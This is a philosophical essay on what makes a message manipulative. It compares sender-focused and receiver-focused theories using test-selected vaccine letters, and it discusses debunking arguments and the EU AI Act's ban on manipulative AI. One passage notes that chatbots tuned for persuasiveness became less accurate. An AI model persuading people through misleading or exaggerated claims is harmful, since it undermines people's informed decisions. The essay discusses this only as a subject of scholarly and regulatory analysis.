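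The claim about what manipulators have in common also faces counterexamples. In another of Gorin's cases, a medical researcher recruits terminally ill patients by telling them, truthfully, that a new drug extends life for twice as long as the standard one. He doesn't mention that this means two months instead of one, and the new drug has nasty side effects. Gorin presents him as a manipulator. Suppose he sincerely thinks the extra month is a good reason to join, and says "twice as long" because it makes patients appreciate that reason. Then he is not indifferent to revealing reasons for joining, so he isn't a manipulator under Klenk's definition, which mentions only those reasons. Klenk could require the method to reveal the reasons against joining as well, but then every leaflet that lists only advantages might count as manipulative.

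Even if all manipulators did pick their methods in this way, Klenk's conclusion would follow only if people who aren't manipulating do not. Every forger wants people to admire his painting, but that isn't what makes him a forger, since every honest painter wants the same. Most objections to Klenk's view concern the claim that non-manipulators don't pick their methods in this way.

### Noggle's levers and Werner's objections

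Robert Noggle gave an influential alternative in his 1996 article "Manipulative Actions". He compared a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each of which has ideal settings. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should fit what the person thinks she has reason to do, and emotions should draw attention to whatever matters most. A manipulator tries to move someone's levers away from their ideal settings. (In later work, including his account of 2025, Noggle describes manipulation as trying to get someone to make a mistake.)

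Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, reconstructs why Noggle chose the influencer's own ideals as the standard for manipulation. Noggle doubted that there are objective standards for emotions, since reasonable people disagree about whether something calls for anger or only annoyance. He also rejected the target's standards, because an influencer who didn't know them could never tell whether she was manipulating. Using the influencer's standards makes manipulating like lying, since a liar says what he himself believes to be false.

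Noggle and Klenk both look at the sender, but they can disagree about the same message. The outreach staff presumably believe that people of 70 ought to worry about their hearts and want the vaccine. Ben's letter moves him towards what they think is the ideal setting, so on Noggle's 1996 view they did not manipulate him. On Klenk's view they did, because they would have used whatever worked. Klenk's manuscript challenges Noggle's view with the example of a school cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where pupils will pick it up. He wants them to eat salad, and their choosing it thoughtlessly is only a side effect of his method, so it is odd to describe him as trying to make them fall short of an ideal. A defender of Noggle can reply that the manager isn't manipulating anyone, and intuitions about this case are probably too weak to settle the matter.

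Werner's objections are more damaging. Noggle accepted that a racist who stirs up racial fear isn't manipulating people if he sincerely thinks the fear is appropriate. Werner imagines a racist school principal who speaks to a pupil from an oppressed group with elaborate condescension because he thinks she ought to fear his group and know her place. He may even want to stop her from thinking clearly, since he considers unthinking obedience ideal for her. He is moving her toward the state of mind he thinks she should have, so on Noggle's view he isn't manipulating her.

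Egon is an even more extreme case. He is convinced that the ideal state for everyone else is whatever serves Egon. He lies, threatens and plays on people's feelings, but as long as he pursues his own interests, he never leads anyone away from what he thinks is ideal for them, so on Noggle's view he never manipulates them. Werner argues that Egon is only the far end of a range that includes ordinary selfish people. The more someone's selfishness distorts his idea of what is good for others, the less often he counts as a manipulator on Noggle's view, which is the opposite of what one would expect.

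The view also gives the wrong answer when such people behave well. Suppose the principal, out of professional habit, is for once helpful and respectful to the pupil. Because he still believes she should stay uneducated, he is leading her astray by his own standards, so the view implies that he manipulates her by teaching her properly.

Klenk's view easily counts Egon as a manipulator, since Egon uses whatever works. It also avoids the absurd result about the principal's good day, because a principal who explains things to a pupil out of a teacher's habit is hardly indifferent to reasons. But the principal's cruelty is still a problem. In one of Werner's variations, he regards his own arrogance as a sign of his group's superiority, and therefore as a valid reason for the pupil to feel awe. He chooses his tone to reveal that reason to her. The reason doesn't exist, but he isn't indifferent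 to reasons, so on Klenk's view he isn't manipulating her. Klenk could insist that the reasons must be real, but then someone who sincerely recommends a useless herbal remedy would be a manipulator too. Any account based entirely on the sender's motives seems too lenient toward sincere bigots.

### Warnings, greetings, children and interviews

Two of Klenk's own examples can be used against his view. One is a passenger who yells to warn the driver of an accident, which he gives as an example of harmless intentional influence. The other is dressing up for a job interview. He argues that manipulation can't include everything between rational persuasion and coercion, because dressing up falls in between and doesn't look like manipulation.

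The passenger yells because yelling is the quickest way to get the driver to brake, and she has no thought of revealing reasons. Klenk can reasonably answer that the driver learns from the shout that something is wrong, and that shouting is about the best way to reveal a reason when there is no time for a sentence. In the manuscript he allows that a picture or a display of emotion can reveal reasons, so the passenger doesn't have to give an argument. This reply works only if she can have an aim she didn't think about, but Klenk never required the relevant attitudes to be conscious.

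Klenk's account gives plausible results for greetings. Most people say good morning out of habit or friendliness, without trying to get anyone to do anything, so Klenk's first condition isn't met. But if an employer trains a receptionist to smile because smiling raises sales, it doesn't sound strange to call the employer's policy mildly manipulative.

Small children are a harder case, because parents constantly distract them, bribe them and make up games to get their shoes on. Klenk accepts that this is manipulation but thinks much of it is fine. He adds that the view explains why we expect parents to give more reasons as their children grow better able to respond to reasons.

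A candidate wears a suit to a job interview because interviewers like suits, and he would have worn a tracksuit if they preferred tracksuits. The suit may show that he takes the job seriously, but that isn't why he chose it, so by Klenk's definition he is manipulating the interviewers.

Klenk's 2022 article has a general reply to complaints like this. He expects the definition to cover a great deal, including very many sales, because sellers usually don't aim to show buyers what reasons they have. He doesn't consider this a problem, because he doesn't treat "manipulation" as a moral term, and whether a manipulative act is wrong is a separate question.

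This answers the objection that the candidate has done nothing wrong, but not the objection that the candidate hasn't manipulated anyone. Klenk made the second kind of objection to the rival theory, which he rejected partly because it would count too much as manipulation and burden designers with excessive requirements. His own theory should meet the same standard. The 2024 article also calls manipulation a morally dubious form of influence and discusses how engineers can design systems that avoid it. If manipulation is morally neutral, engineers need some further reason to avoid it, but if it is dubious, then there is something dubious about the suit.

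Klenk could say that manipulation is always objectionable but often too slightly to matter, and he leaves room for such a view. But it would be strange to object even slightly to wearing a suit to an interview. Or he could treat "manipulation" as a technical term, useful for sorting influences before judging them. But people who complain that an app manipulates them think they have already said what is wrong with it. If the term is only technical, they haven't, and Klenk would have to explain separately why indifference to reasons is bad in an app and harmless in an interview.

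Messages that involve many choices raise a further difficulty. Klenk holds that an act either is or isn't manipulative, although its wrongness can come in degrees. Suppose Anna's doctor orders the points in her letter by how serious she thinks they are, but opens with a friendly line about the weather because patients then read on. She chose the order to reveal reasons and the friendly line because it works. We can classify each choice, but the definition includes no rule for combining the results into one verdict on the letter.

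### What it takes to reveal a reason

All of these verdicts depend on what counts as revealing a reason. In Klenk's manuscript, a method reveals reasons if it makes a person more likely to act, think or feel as her reasons support, and to do so because she recognises those reasons. Emotional appeals can qualify. "Your father died of a heart attack at 60" is frightening, but it may also help a patient see how much is at stake.

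This still leaves unclear what counts as revealing reasons. The pharmacy reminder that a vaccine was "waiting for you" contains hardly any reasons, but many recipients already knew why vaccination is sensible, and it may have helped them act on what they knew. If that counts as revealing reasons, most reminders do. If it doesn't, a friend who texts "don't forget your pills" because texting works is a manipulator. It is also unclear whether a listener's reasons depend on her own goals or on what is really good for her. Werner raises a similar problem for Noggle, whose influencers have to rely on their own ideals while also judging what is good for somebody else. A doctor who thinks long life matters most, writing to a patient who cares more about staying independent, needs to know whose priorities to appeal to.

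Klenk acknowledges that the notion needs more work and that it isn't yet clear how to detect indifference in practice. He tentatively suggests comparing what the sender chose with what the sender would have chosen if the aim had been to reveal reasons to this particular person. A difference could be a sign of manipulation.

This comparison gives no sign of manipulation in Ben's letter, even though the office that sent it was as indifferent as any sender could be. Anna's doctor did aim to reveal reasons to a patient much like Ben, and she wrote the same letter word for word. Klenk offers the comparison only as evidence, not as a definition, so this doesn't refute his view. But an inspector who relied on it would in effect be checking Ben's letter against a good letter, and she could do that without knowing anything about the history of Ben's letter.

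## Whether manipulation lies in the sender's choice or the listener's mind

Many philosophers would judge Ben's letter without its history, because they hold receiver-side accounts, which identify manipulation by damage to the listener's thinking. Victims tend to complain about such damage. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago plants evidence that Othello's wife, Desdemona, is unfaithful, and Othello kills her. The worst part of Iago's scheme seems to be what it did to Othello's mind.

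Consent gives another reason to start with the listener. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulating patients undermines their consent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Ben read true information, thought about his heart and agreed to be vaccinated. If the office manipulated him, and manipulation undermines consent, then the nurse perhaps shouldn't have vaccinated him, which is absurd. A defender of the indifference view can reply that only some manipulation undermines consent, but she then has to say which kind does, and the natural answer is the kind that damages the patient's thinking.

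### Hidden influence, interference and mistakes

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defended an influential receiver-side account in 2019, defining manipulation as "hidden influence" that moves people in a way they aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Someone who can see an influence can think about it and reject it, so hiding it removes a chance to resist. The account also separates manipulation from coercion, which is done openly, as when a robber shows a gun.

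Manipulation can be obvious to its target. Klenk's 2022 article uses an example from Anne Barnhill, in which Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous and spends a weekend telling her how sick with fear her parents will be. She knows what he is doing, but she feels so guilty that she cancels. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. But Mike's intention is just as obvious as his influence, and so is that of a teenager who nags for a new phone.

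Massimo Renzo's account (2025) handles Janice better. He thinks that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. If New York is safe enough, Janice has good reason to go, and Mike's guilt trip stops her from acting on it. Renzo stresses that manipulators use their victims' reasoning. Iago, for example, needs Othello to draw conclusions from the evidence, and so turns Othello's judgement against him. This helps explain why manipulation feels like a violation, but the account needs to specify which reasons count. Janice's reasons might depend on what she wants or on what is good for her, and Mike would say that he was helping her respond to what is good for her.

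In his 2025 book, Robert Noggle treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an exaggerated fear. Pressure induces akrasia, which means acting against your own better judgement. Janice, for example, may give in only because the guilt is unpleasant, while still thinking that she should go. Noggle can therefore explain what nagging and lying have in common, which the hidden-influence account can't. However, people who give in to pressure don't always make a mistake. A parent may sensibly decide that buying her teenager a phone is better than another month of arguments, and the teenager still seems to have manipulated her.

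None of these things seems to have happened to Ben. He could see what the letter was urging him to do and why, and he signed up for a good reason.

### Four letters

A sender may or may not select a message for its effect, and the message may work through the reader's reasons or around them, so there are four combinations. Anna's and Ben's letters both work through the reader's reasons. For the other two combinations, suppose a letter truthfully says the vaccine halves the risk of a rare complication but leaves out that the risk falls from two in 10,000 to one in 10,000.

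The outreach office sends Clara this letter, which had the highest sign-up rate. The staff know it did best because readers overestimate the danger, and they keep it for that reason. Clara is frightened and signs up. Dora gets the same letter from a doctor who sincerely thinks it is the clearest way to explain the benefit, and Dora is frightened too.

The table shows whether the sender manipulated the reader on each account.

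| Letter | How the sender chose the wording | Effect on the reader | Indifference view | Hidden influence | Interference with reasons | Induced mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's | Judged which reasons matter | Weighs real reasons | No | No | No | No |
| Ben's | Highest sign-up rate | Weighs real reasons | Yes | Probably not | No | No |
| Clara's | Highest sign-up rate | Overestimates the danger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
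| Dora's | Judged which reasons matter | Overestimates the danger | No | No, if it must be intentional | No | Only if the mistake can be unintended |

The accounts agree about Anna and Clara. The "probably not" for Ben reflects an ambiguity in the hidden-influence account. The more sensible test is whether Ben can see what is influencing him, and he can, because it is the sentence about the heart. One could say that part of the influence is hidden because he doesn't know about the other 199 variants, but Anna doesn't know about the point her doctor crossed out either, and hardly any reader sees a writer's discarded drafts.

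Dora's letter is awkward for an account based only on the listener's mind. Her thinking went wrong in the same way as Clara's, yet most people would say that her doctor misled her by accident. Most of the accounts avoid calling this manipulation by also requiring something of the sender. Renzo requires intentional interference. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) quotes Susser and his colleagues, who describe manipulation as influencing people "intentionally and covertly". These accounts require an intention to get round the listener's reasoning, while the indifference view requires a lack of interest in revealing reasons.

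The difference matters if software runs the test and automatically sends Clara the winning letter without any of the staff ever reading it. Nobody would then intend to interfere with her reasoning, so on Renzo's account nobody would manipulate her. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) raises the same objection to accounts based on intention, using the case of automatically tested web pages.

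A receiver-side theorist could stop requiring an intention, but then Dora's doctor would be a manipulator as well. To count Clara's automated letter as manipulative but not Dora's, the theorist has to ask why each letter contains its misleading sentence. Clara's contains it because it misleads people into signing up, and Dora's because a doctor thought it was clear. This is a good argument that history matters to manipulation, but it does not show that history is enough when, as in Ben's case, nothing goes wrong in the reader's mind.

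### The same words in different acts

The simplest objection to the indifference view's verdict on Ben is that Anna read the same words and responded the same way.

The best reply is that manipulating is something people do, and two acts can differ morally even if they have the same result. A sincere apology and an insincere one can use the same words and comfort the listener equally, but only the insincere speaker has done anything wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a physical example. A man on a crowded subway train deliberately bumps a rival out of the door just before it closes, to make him late for a job interview. Passengers on such a train often bump into one another, and an accidental bump could have sent the rival out at the same moment, but this doesn't excuse the man.

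The insincere apology shows that identical messages can deserve different verdicts, but it is wrong because apologising conveys that you are sorry. The same reasoning applies to Ben's letter only if sending it conveys something false about the sender, such as that someone at the clinic chose these points because they matter most to Ben. A letter signed by his own doctor might well convey that. A leaflet from an outreach office probably doesn't, and readers who expect official leaflets to be tested won't take it that way.

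### Acting manipulatively and being manipulated

The indifference view leaves open whether Ben was manipulated, so *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* gives a separate account of being manipulated. Klenk proposes that a person's behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. For example, Othello was entitled to the truth, but Iago lied to him, and this injustice explains why Othello killed Desdemona.

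Klenk also imagines that Desdemona really was unfaithful. Othello's belief is then true, but he could still complain about how he came to have it. If a bad dream had given him the belief instead, the killing would be tragic but he would not have been manipulated. So on this account, the listener's complaint also depends on how the belief was formed.

An injustice can contribute to behaviour without making it manipulated. In an example that Klenk takes from David Enoch, a kidnapper locks a woman in a cellar with little but a piano, and she comes to love playing. Klenk denies that her passion is manipulated, because she would have developed it in similar circumstances without the injustice, for example if she had been snowed in with a piano.

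This suggests that Ben was not manipulated. Even if the office wronged him in how it chose its words, he would have signed up after getting the same letter from a conscientious doctor. Clara is different, because a letter that gave her both numbers would not have frightened her. We can then say that the office acted manipulatively towards Ben without manipulating him, much as someone can drive recklessly without hitting anyone. Marcia Baron similarly thinks that manipulating can consist of aiming to get someone to do what you want while being reckless about how you do it.

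But the same reasoning is a problem for Klenk's verdict on Othello. If Desdemona really was unfaithful, an honest friend could have told Othello, and he would have believed it without any injustice. By the standard Klenk applied to the pianist, Othello's true belief would not be manipulated, although Klenk thinks it was. If he relaxes the standard for Othello, he may have to relax it for Ben too. Klenk says a full defence would need a longer discussion of which explanations count.

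It is also unclear whether the office did Ben an injustice. Klenk thinks manipulative behaviour is itself an injustice, though sometimes a trivial one. This claim fits badly with his use of "manipulation" elsewhere as a morally neutral term. Together with the indifference view, the claim also implies that the job candidate in the suit does his interviewers a small injustice.

The distinction between acting manipulatively and being manipulated therefore settles only part of the dispute. A critic of the office and someone who thinks Ben's decision was entirely his own need not contradict each other, but they may still disagree about whether indifference to someone's reasons is a fault when his reasoning is intact.

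### What ordinary people count as manipulation

Klenk supports his account with an unpublished experiment he ran with Xun Liu and Jeffrey Hancock in 2021. Participants read short descriptions of standard cases of manipulation, including Othello's, and judged whether the victim had been deceived, harmed, played or unconsciously influenced. They agreed that the cases were manipulation but disagreed considerably about why.

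Klenk argues that people evolved to be good at spotting cheats, so we should be reluctant to conclude that most of them misunderstand manipulation. He thinks they may all be picking up on injustice, which takes various forms. But people can be good at recognising something without being able to say what it is. Most English speakers can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, but many would give the wrong rule if asked why. Klenk replies that it matters which explanation people accept, since different things follow from being deceived and from losing one's autonomy. Even if that is so, it doesn't show that evolution made people good at explaining manipulation.

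The experiment also can't show whether ordinary people care about how the sender chose the message, because all four answers concern what happened to the victim. Researchers would learn more by showing people two identical letters, telling them how each was written, and asking whether either sender was manipulative.

There is some evidence that people can feel manipulated by something they have noticed. Cardiff University cites a 2021 study of manipulative web design whose title quotes a user saying "I am definitely manipulated, even when I am aware of it". This counts against the hidden-influence account, at least as a description of how people use the word "manipulated".

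### Counting both factors by degree

The accounts so far try to say what all manipulation has in common. Shlomo Cohen rejects this approach in *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* (2025). In the opening chapter, *An Elusive Concept*, he says that philosophers lack a wide theory of manipulation. His own theory treats manipulation as a cluster concept, meaning that cases resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees and there is no set of features that every case must have.

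Cohen thinks a metaphor holds the cluster together. In his view, to call an influence manipulative is to see it as operating a person like a mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he lists several features that make the metaphor more apt. Some concern the sender, such as intending to influence someone in this mechanical way. Others concern the listener, such as exploiting her psychological weaknesses or affecting her in ways she doesn't want. The metaphor also fits better if the influence isn't transparent or differs from what people would expect in the situation.

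On this view, the office's way of choosing Ben's letter makes it slightly more manipulative than Anna's. The office tested wordings on patients to see which worked, and Ben may not have expected that from a clinic. But the letter exploited no weakness and had no unwanted effect on him, so it is still close to the innocent end of the scale. Clara's letter is much more manipulative because it also exploited her poor grasp of risk.

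Cohen's view explains why people who agree on all the facts about Ben may hesitate to call his letter manipulative. It also supports the weak form of the process-based claim, that history is one factor among several. But it leaves open how much each feature counts, so two people could both accept it and still rank Ben's letter quite differently.

In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen argues that manipulation isn't always wrong even to some extent, because no feature that would make it wrong, such as deception or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. For example, he counts soothing a nervous guest's insecurities as manipulation and sees nothing bad in it. On his view, being manipulative doesn't itself count against an influence, so someone who objects to what the office did still has to identify a feature of it that was bad.

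### A parallel from the free-will debate

Philosophers of free will have a similar dispute about more drastic cases. Suppose someone secretly operates on a man's brain to give him a murderer's values, and he then commits a murder. Most people think he isn't responsible. Determinism is the view that past events and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Some philosophers argue that if it is true, ordinary people are no more responsible for their actions than this man is. Compatibilists, who think people can be responsible even if determinism is true, usually reply by pointing to a difference between him and ordinary people.

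Manipulator-focused views hold that the manipulator makes the difference. In *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, De Marco and Cyr (2024) describe the underlying insight as the idea that being subject to another agent's will affects our freedom and responsibility. Bypassing views instead hold that it matters how the man got his new values. The surgeon put them there without engaging the man's capacity to assess and revise what he values.

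One way to decide between these views is to consider a case with no manipulator. *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* (De Marco, 2022) discusses one from Xiaofei Liu. Plum grows up surrounded by radio signals that a machine sends out at random, and nobody designed or controls the machine. The signals shape his character and values, and he eventually kills White. If Plum isn't responsible, the explanation can't be that somebody manipulated him.

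Liu thinks that Plum is responsible, because he is no different from an ordinary person in a deterministic universe. He also argues that if bypassing theorists excuse Plum, they must excuse everyone whose actions are determined, which means giving up compatibilism. If they don't excuse him, they lose their reason for excusing the man whose brain the surgeon altered.

De Marco replies that the answer depends on what the signals do. Suppose they suddenly replace Plum's long-held values, and he can no longer resist killing White except by drawing on other values that the signals gave him. This doesn't happen to ordinary people, so bypassing theorists can excuse Plum without excusing everyone. Milder influences needn't remove any responsibility. In an example from Alfred Mele, Carl has given up snacks but sometimes gives in to his daily cravings. A manipulator uses subliminal messages to add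 one more craving a day, and Carl gives in to it about 5 percent of the time. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating a snack depends on whether the craving came from the manipulator or arose normally.

Persuasive letters are much more like Carl's cravings than like brain surgery. Ben is responsible for his decision to sign up, regardless of how the office chose its words. But Carl can be responsible for eating the snack and still have a complaint against whoever flashed the messages, so Ben's responsibility doesn't mean the office treated him well.

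Removing the manipulator also has a different result when the question is whether anyone was manipulated. Suppose a doctor writes an honest letter that includes both numbers, but a printer fault removes them and leaves the sentence that frightened Clara. The patient who gets the letter will be just as frightened, but few people would say that anyone manipulated her. Natural causes can affect a listener's reasoning as badly as a person can, which favours bypassing views of responsibility. Manipulation seems to need something more, and the automated test has it, because it keeps the misleading sentence for its effect on readers.

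### The European ban on manipulative AI

Lawmakers also have to decide whether to look at the sender or the listener. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems. A 2023 version quoted by El-Sayed and colleagues covers systems that work on people subliminally or by "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" means. Either the objective or the effect must be a material change in how people behave, brought about by appreciably impairing their capacity for an informed decision. The system must also cause someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The Act as adopted in 2024 kept objective and effect as alternatives.

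"Objective" seems to refer to the sender and "effect" to the listener, but both are tied to the same result, a person whose ability to decide has been impaired. A company that wants sales and doesn't care how it gets them does not have the objective of impairing anyone's decisions, so its indifference alone doesn't bring it under the ban. If an AI system had written and tested Ben's letter, the ban would not apply, because the letter left his ability to decide intact. Clara's letter might count as impairing her decision, but a flu vaccination is not a significant harm. The ban would much more plausibly cover a misleading letter of the same kind that sold people ruinous loans, even if the lender never found out why it worked.

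The word "purposefully" makes this less certain. If it requires a human purpose, a lender could escape the ban by letting software choose the wording. If a technique can have a purpose because the system uses it for its effect on people, as the etiological theory allows, the lender can't escape so easily. In its guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission leans towards the broader reading, which requires only that a technique objectively aims to undermine people's free choice. The Commission also distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which, like Ben's letter, gives people accurate information and leaves them able to judge it for themselves.

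Regulators can act without settling the philosophical dispute. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who proposes a right against manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is enough if it picks out the forms that governments should regulate. But the definition regulators choose can affect the result. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) describes manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". Ben could argue that the office failed to respect his capacity to choose, since it would have sent him a misleading letter if that had worked better. The office could answer that it sent him nothing that interfered with his choice. Ben's argument would be much weaker under the Act, which uses the words "impairing" and "informed decision".

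The definition also affects what evidence an investigator needs. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative AI output as output likely to change people's beliefs or behaviour by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making. An investigator could apply this definition by reading the messages and studying how people respond to them, though El-Sayed and colleagues admit that even this can be difficult because real persuaders mix methods. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence about health and also shames clients about their bodies. To apply the indifference view, the investigator would also need to know how the company scored the messages and which ones it rejected, and only the company may have those records.

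## Why learning a message's history can undermine the belief it produced

Ben doesn't know how the outreach office chose his letter. Suppose a neighbour who works there tells him about the 200 variants and the scoring. He may well become less sure that the vaccine protects his heart, even though the neighbour told him nothing about vaccines or hearts. If he is right to become less sure, a message's history matters to the person who believed it as well as to anyone judging the sender.

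### Two ways to lose a reason

The philosopher John Pollock explained how information can weaken a belief without being evidence that the belief is false. His *Justification and Defeat* (1994) distinguishes two kinds of defeater, which is his term for information that defeats a reason. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the conclusion is false. If a wall looks red to you, and the man who painted it tells you that he painted it white, his testimony is a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater weakens the link between the reason and the conclusion. Suppose you learn that red lights are shining on the wall, and that red lights can make things look red when they aren't. You still have no evidence that the wall isn't red, because a red wall would look red in that light too, but its looking red is no longer much evidence of its colour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of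 Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock was developing Roderick Chisholm's idea that we may presume things are as they appear until we learn that something about our surroundings is abnormal.

Pollock states the link as a conditional. The wall's looking red is a reason to believe that it is red as long as it wouldn't look red unless it were red. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that conditional. For the letters, the conditional is that the letter wouldn't say the vaccine protects the heart unless that were true. Anna can be fairly confident of this, because her doctor would have left the point out if she had thought it false. Ben assumed something similar, and his neighbour has given him a reason to doubt it. A large new trial that found no benefit for the heart would instead have been a rebutting defeater.

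Ben still has the letter, and its contents haven't changed. In *Undercutting Defeat*, McGrath explains that someone who loses a justification through defeat, unlike someone who forgets it, keeps the ground for her belief, but the ground no longer justifies it. McGrath also counts it as defeat when the ground still supports the belief, but less than before, and that may be all that has happened to Ben.

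### The argument about Ben's letter

The case for saying that Ben should stop believing the letter has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Ben believes that the vaccine protects his heart because the letter convinced him.
2. A letter that convinced him just as well would have reached him whether or not this were true.
3. Learning this removes the support that the letter gave his belief.
4. So Ben should suspend the belief until he has other grounds for it.

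Ben may have believed it anyway. If his sister is a nurse and told him about flu and the heart last winter, the neighbour's story doesn't undermine what she told him. The case is less clear if he can't remember where he got the idea. Scott Sturgeon has argued that an undercutting defeater weakens a belief only when combined with a further belief about what the first is based on, so the story wouldn't undermine Ben's view about hearts until he connected that view with the letter. Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, defends Pollock against this argument. The dispute matters in practice because people often remember a claim long after they have forgotten its source.

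Premise 2 is the most doubtful. If the vaccine did nothing for the heart, the medical leaflet that the clerk copied from would presumably not have mentioned hearts, and neither would the clerk's letter. A letter about protecting grandchildren might have done best in the test instead, and Ben might have signed up without forming any belief about his heart. So premise 2 seems false of Ben's belief about his heart. It seems closer to true of his belief that he ought to get vaccinated, because the office was going to send him whatever wording got people to book. But it isn't quite true of that belief either, because the health service would hardly have run a campaign for a useless vaccine.

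The premise is much more plausible when the sender has settled the conclusion in advance and nobody limits the claims in the variants. A company with a worthless supplement can test letters until one sells it. If the outreach office had asked a language model for 200 letters and let it claim any benefit, the winning letter could have mentioned a benefit to the heart whether or not the vaccine had one. Hackenburg and colleagues made chatbots more persuasive but somewhat less accurate, so users of those chatbots have more reason for doubt than Ben has.

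Some readers can support premise 2 from what they know about themselves. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander recalls reading rival accounts of ancient history that each seemed practically proven. Since some of them had to be wrong, he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors of archaeology instead. He didn't need to know how anyone had chosen the arguments to see that his being convinced showed very little. But the same policy of trusting experts would lead Ben to trust the medical authorities, who recommend the vaccine.

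Premise 3 depends on what Ben took from the letter. He can't check for himself whether flu sets off heart trouble, so he relied on the clinic's word, which is worth less if the clinic would have sent him an exaggeration had it scored better. The case is different when readers can check the argument themselves. Suppose a teacher tries 200 proofs of a theorem on different classes and keeps the one that pupils find most convincing. A pupil who learns this should trust her feeling of conviction less, but she can still check the proof line by line. If every line follows, the theorem is true however the teacher chose the proof. She does need to remember that the chosen proof may contain the kind of mistake that pupils miss.

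The conclusion that Ben should suspend his belief is too strong for his case. Someone whose evidence has become weaker should be less confident, but can still hold the belief. *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (Yarandi 2023) describes "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant influence on a belief is worrying but does not justify giving the belief up. Yarandi argues that the person still has a practical reason to do something, and for Ben the obvious thing is to ask someone.

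Suspending the belief also wouldn't oblige Ben to cancel his appointment. Pollock separates reasoning about what to believe from reasoning about what to do. If the reasons for two picnic sites are evenly balanced, you should pick one, but a doctor whose evidence is evenly balanced between two diseases may do best to treat neither, since the wrong treatment could be worse than waiting. In both cases you should admit that you don't know, then choose based on the consequences of each option. Ben's choice is more like the picnic, since the injection is free and his doctor would also recommend it.

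### Other arguments from a belief's origin

Philosophers call arguments that undermine a belief by explaining its origin genealogical or debunking arguments. Nietzsche thought that belief in God would fall away once people saw how it had originated. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the general pattern. If a person's belief is explained by an "off track" process, meaning one that doesn't track the truth, such as flipping a coin, then the belief is unjustified. Kahane says that on some views of justification, an off-track belief may stay justified while the believer knows nothing of its origin, but that no plausible view allows it to stay justified once she finds out.

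For Kahane, an off-track process undermines a belief only if it leaves no room for anything that does track the truth. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity, but this doesn't count against his belief. Ben's belief about his heart doesn't meet the condition if a clerk carefully copied the fact from a medical leaflet, since the test then explains only why the clerk's version reached him. Clara's exaggerated fear probably does meet it. The misleading sentence stayed in her letter because it misleads, and that explanation has nothing to do with how dangerous the complication is.

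Kahane also discusses an observation by Derek Parfit that applies neatly to tested messages. Most people would rather have a pain behind them than a smaller pain to come, and evolution can explain why. Parfit thought this explanation did little harm to the attitude itself, but he thought it did show that wide agreement is no evidence that the attitude is justified, because we would all share it anyway. In the same way, the clinic can't cite the high sign-up rate of Ben's letter as a sign that the letter is right. The test would have found a letter with a high rate in any case. (Kahane thinks Parfit conceded too little, because where an attitude rests on nothing but intuition, the explanation can also leave people with no justification for believing that it is right.)

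Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, uses evolution to argue against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of what anyone thinks of them. She points out that evolution has had an enormous influence on what people value, and she challenges realists to explain how that influence is related to the independent truths. If there is no relation, our values could be mostly correct only by a remarkable coincidence. If realists say that our ancestors survived because they grasped the truth about value, they are offering a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks it is worse than the simpler hypothesis that certain attitudes helped people to have surviving children whether or not the attitudes were true. She concludes that we should give up realism, so her argument doesn't threaten the view that values depend on our attitudes.

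Ben can challenge the outreach office in a similar way by asking how its method of choosing letters is related to the truth about flu. Unlike Street's realists, the office might have an ordinary answer, for example that a pharmacist read all 200 variants first.

Of these writers, Roger White is the most sceptical about debunking. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of someone who believes that his friend Tom has had a boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen. The memory is both the cause of the belief and a good reason for it, so giving a belief's cause doesn't discredit it. Many causes are not reasons, though. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that people who had studied at Oxford in his day mostly accepted a certain distinction in the philosophy of language, while those who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it, although both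 groups knew the same arguments. Cohen had gone to Oxford more or less on a whim. White denies that such an influence undermines a belief merely because it is unrelated to the belief's truth. He thinks that if Cohen should worry, it is because intelligent people disagree with him.

White has a good reason to resist. Suppose a general rule let us keep a belief only if we could show, without relying on the reasoning that led to it, that we were likely to be right. We would be left with hardly any beliefs, because nobody can independently show that she isn't dreaming.

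Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, agrees that the general rule is too demanding but thinks White concedes too much. On her view, we have to revise a belief when we have good independent reason to think we are mistaken, but not merely because we lack independent proof that we are right. An independent reason is one that doesn't rest on the belief itself or on the arguments that led to it. Her main example is close to Ben's situation. You take part in an experiment, watch a video, and then read data that convince you that pet therapy helps chronically ill elderly patients, so you buy your grandmother a puppy. Then the experimenters email to say that hidden images in the video primed half of the participants to read the data in a particular way, and that everyone in that half found the data compelling. They can't tell you which half you were in.

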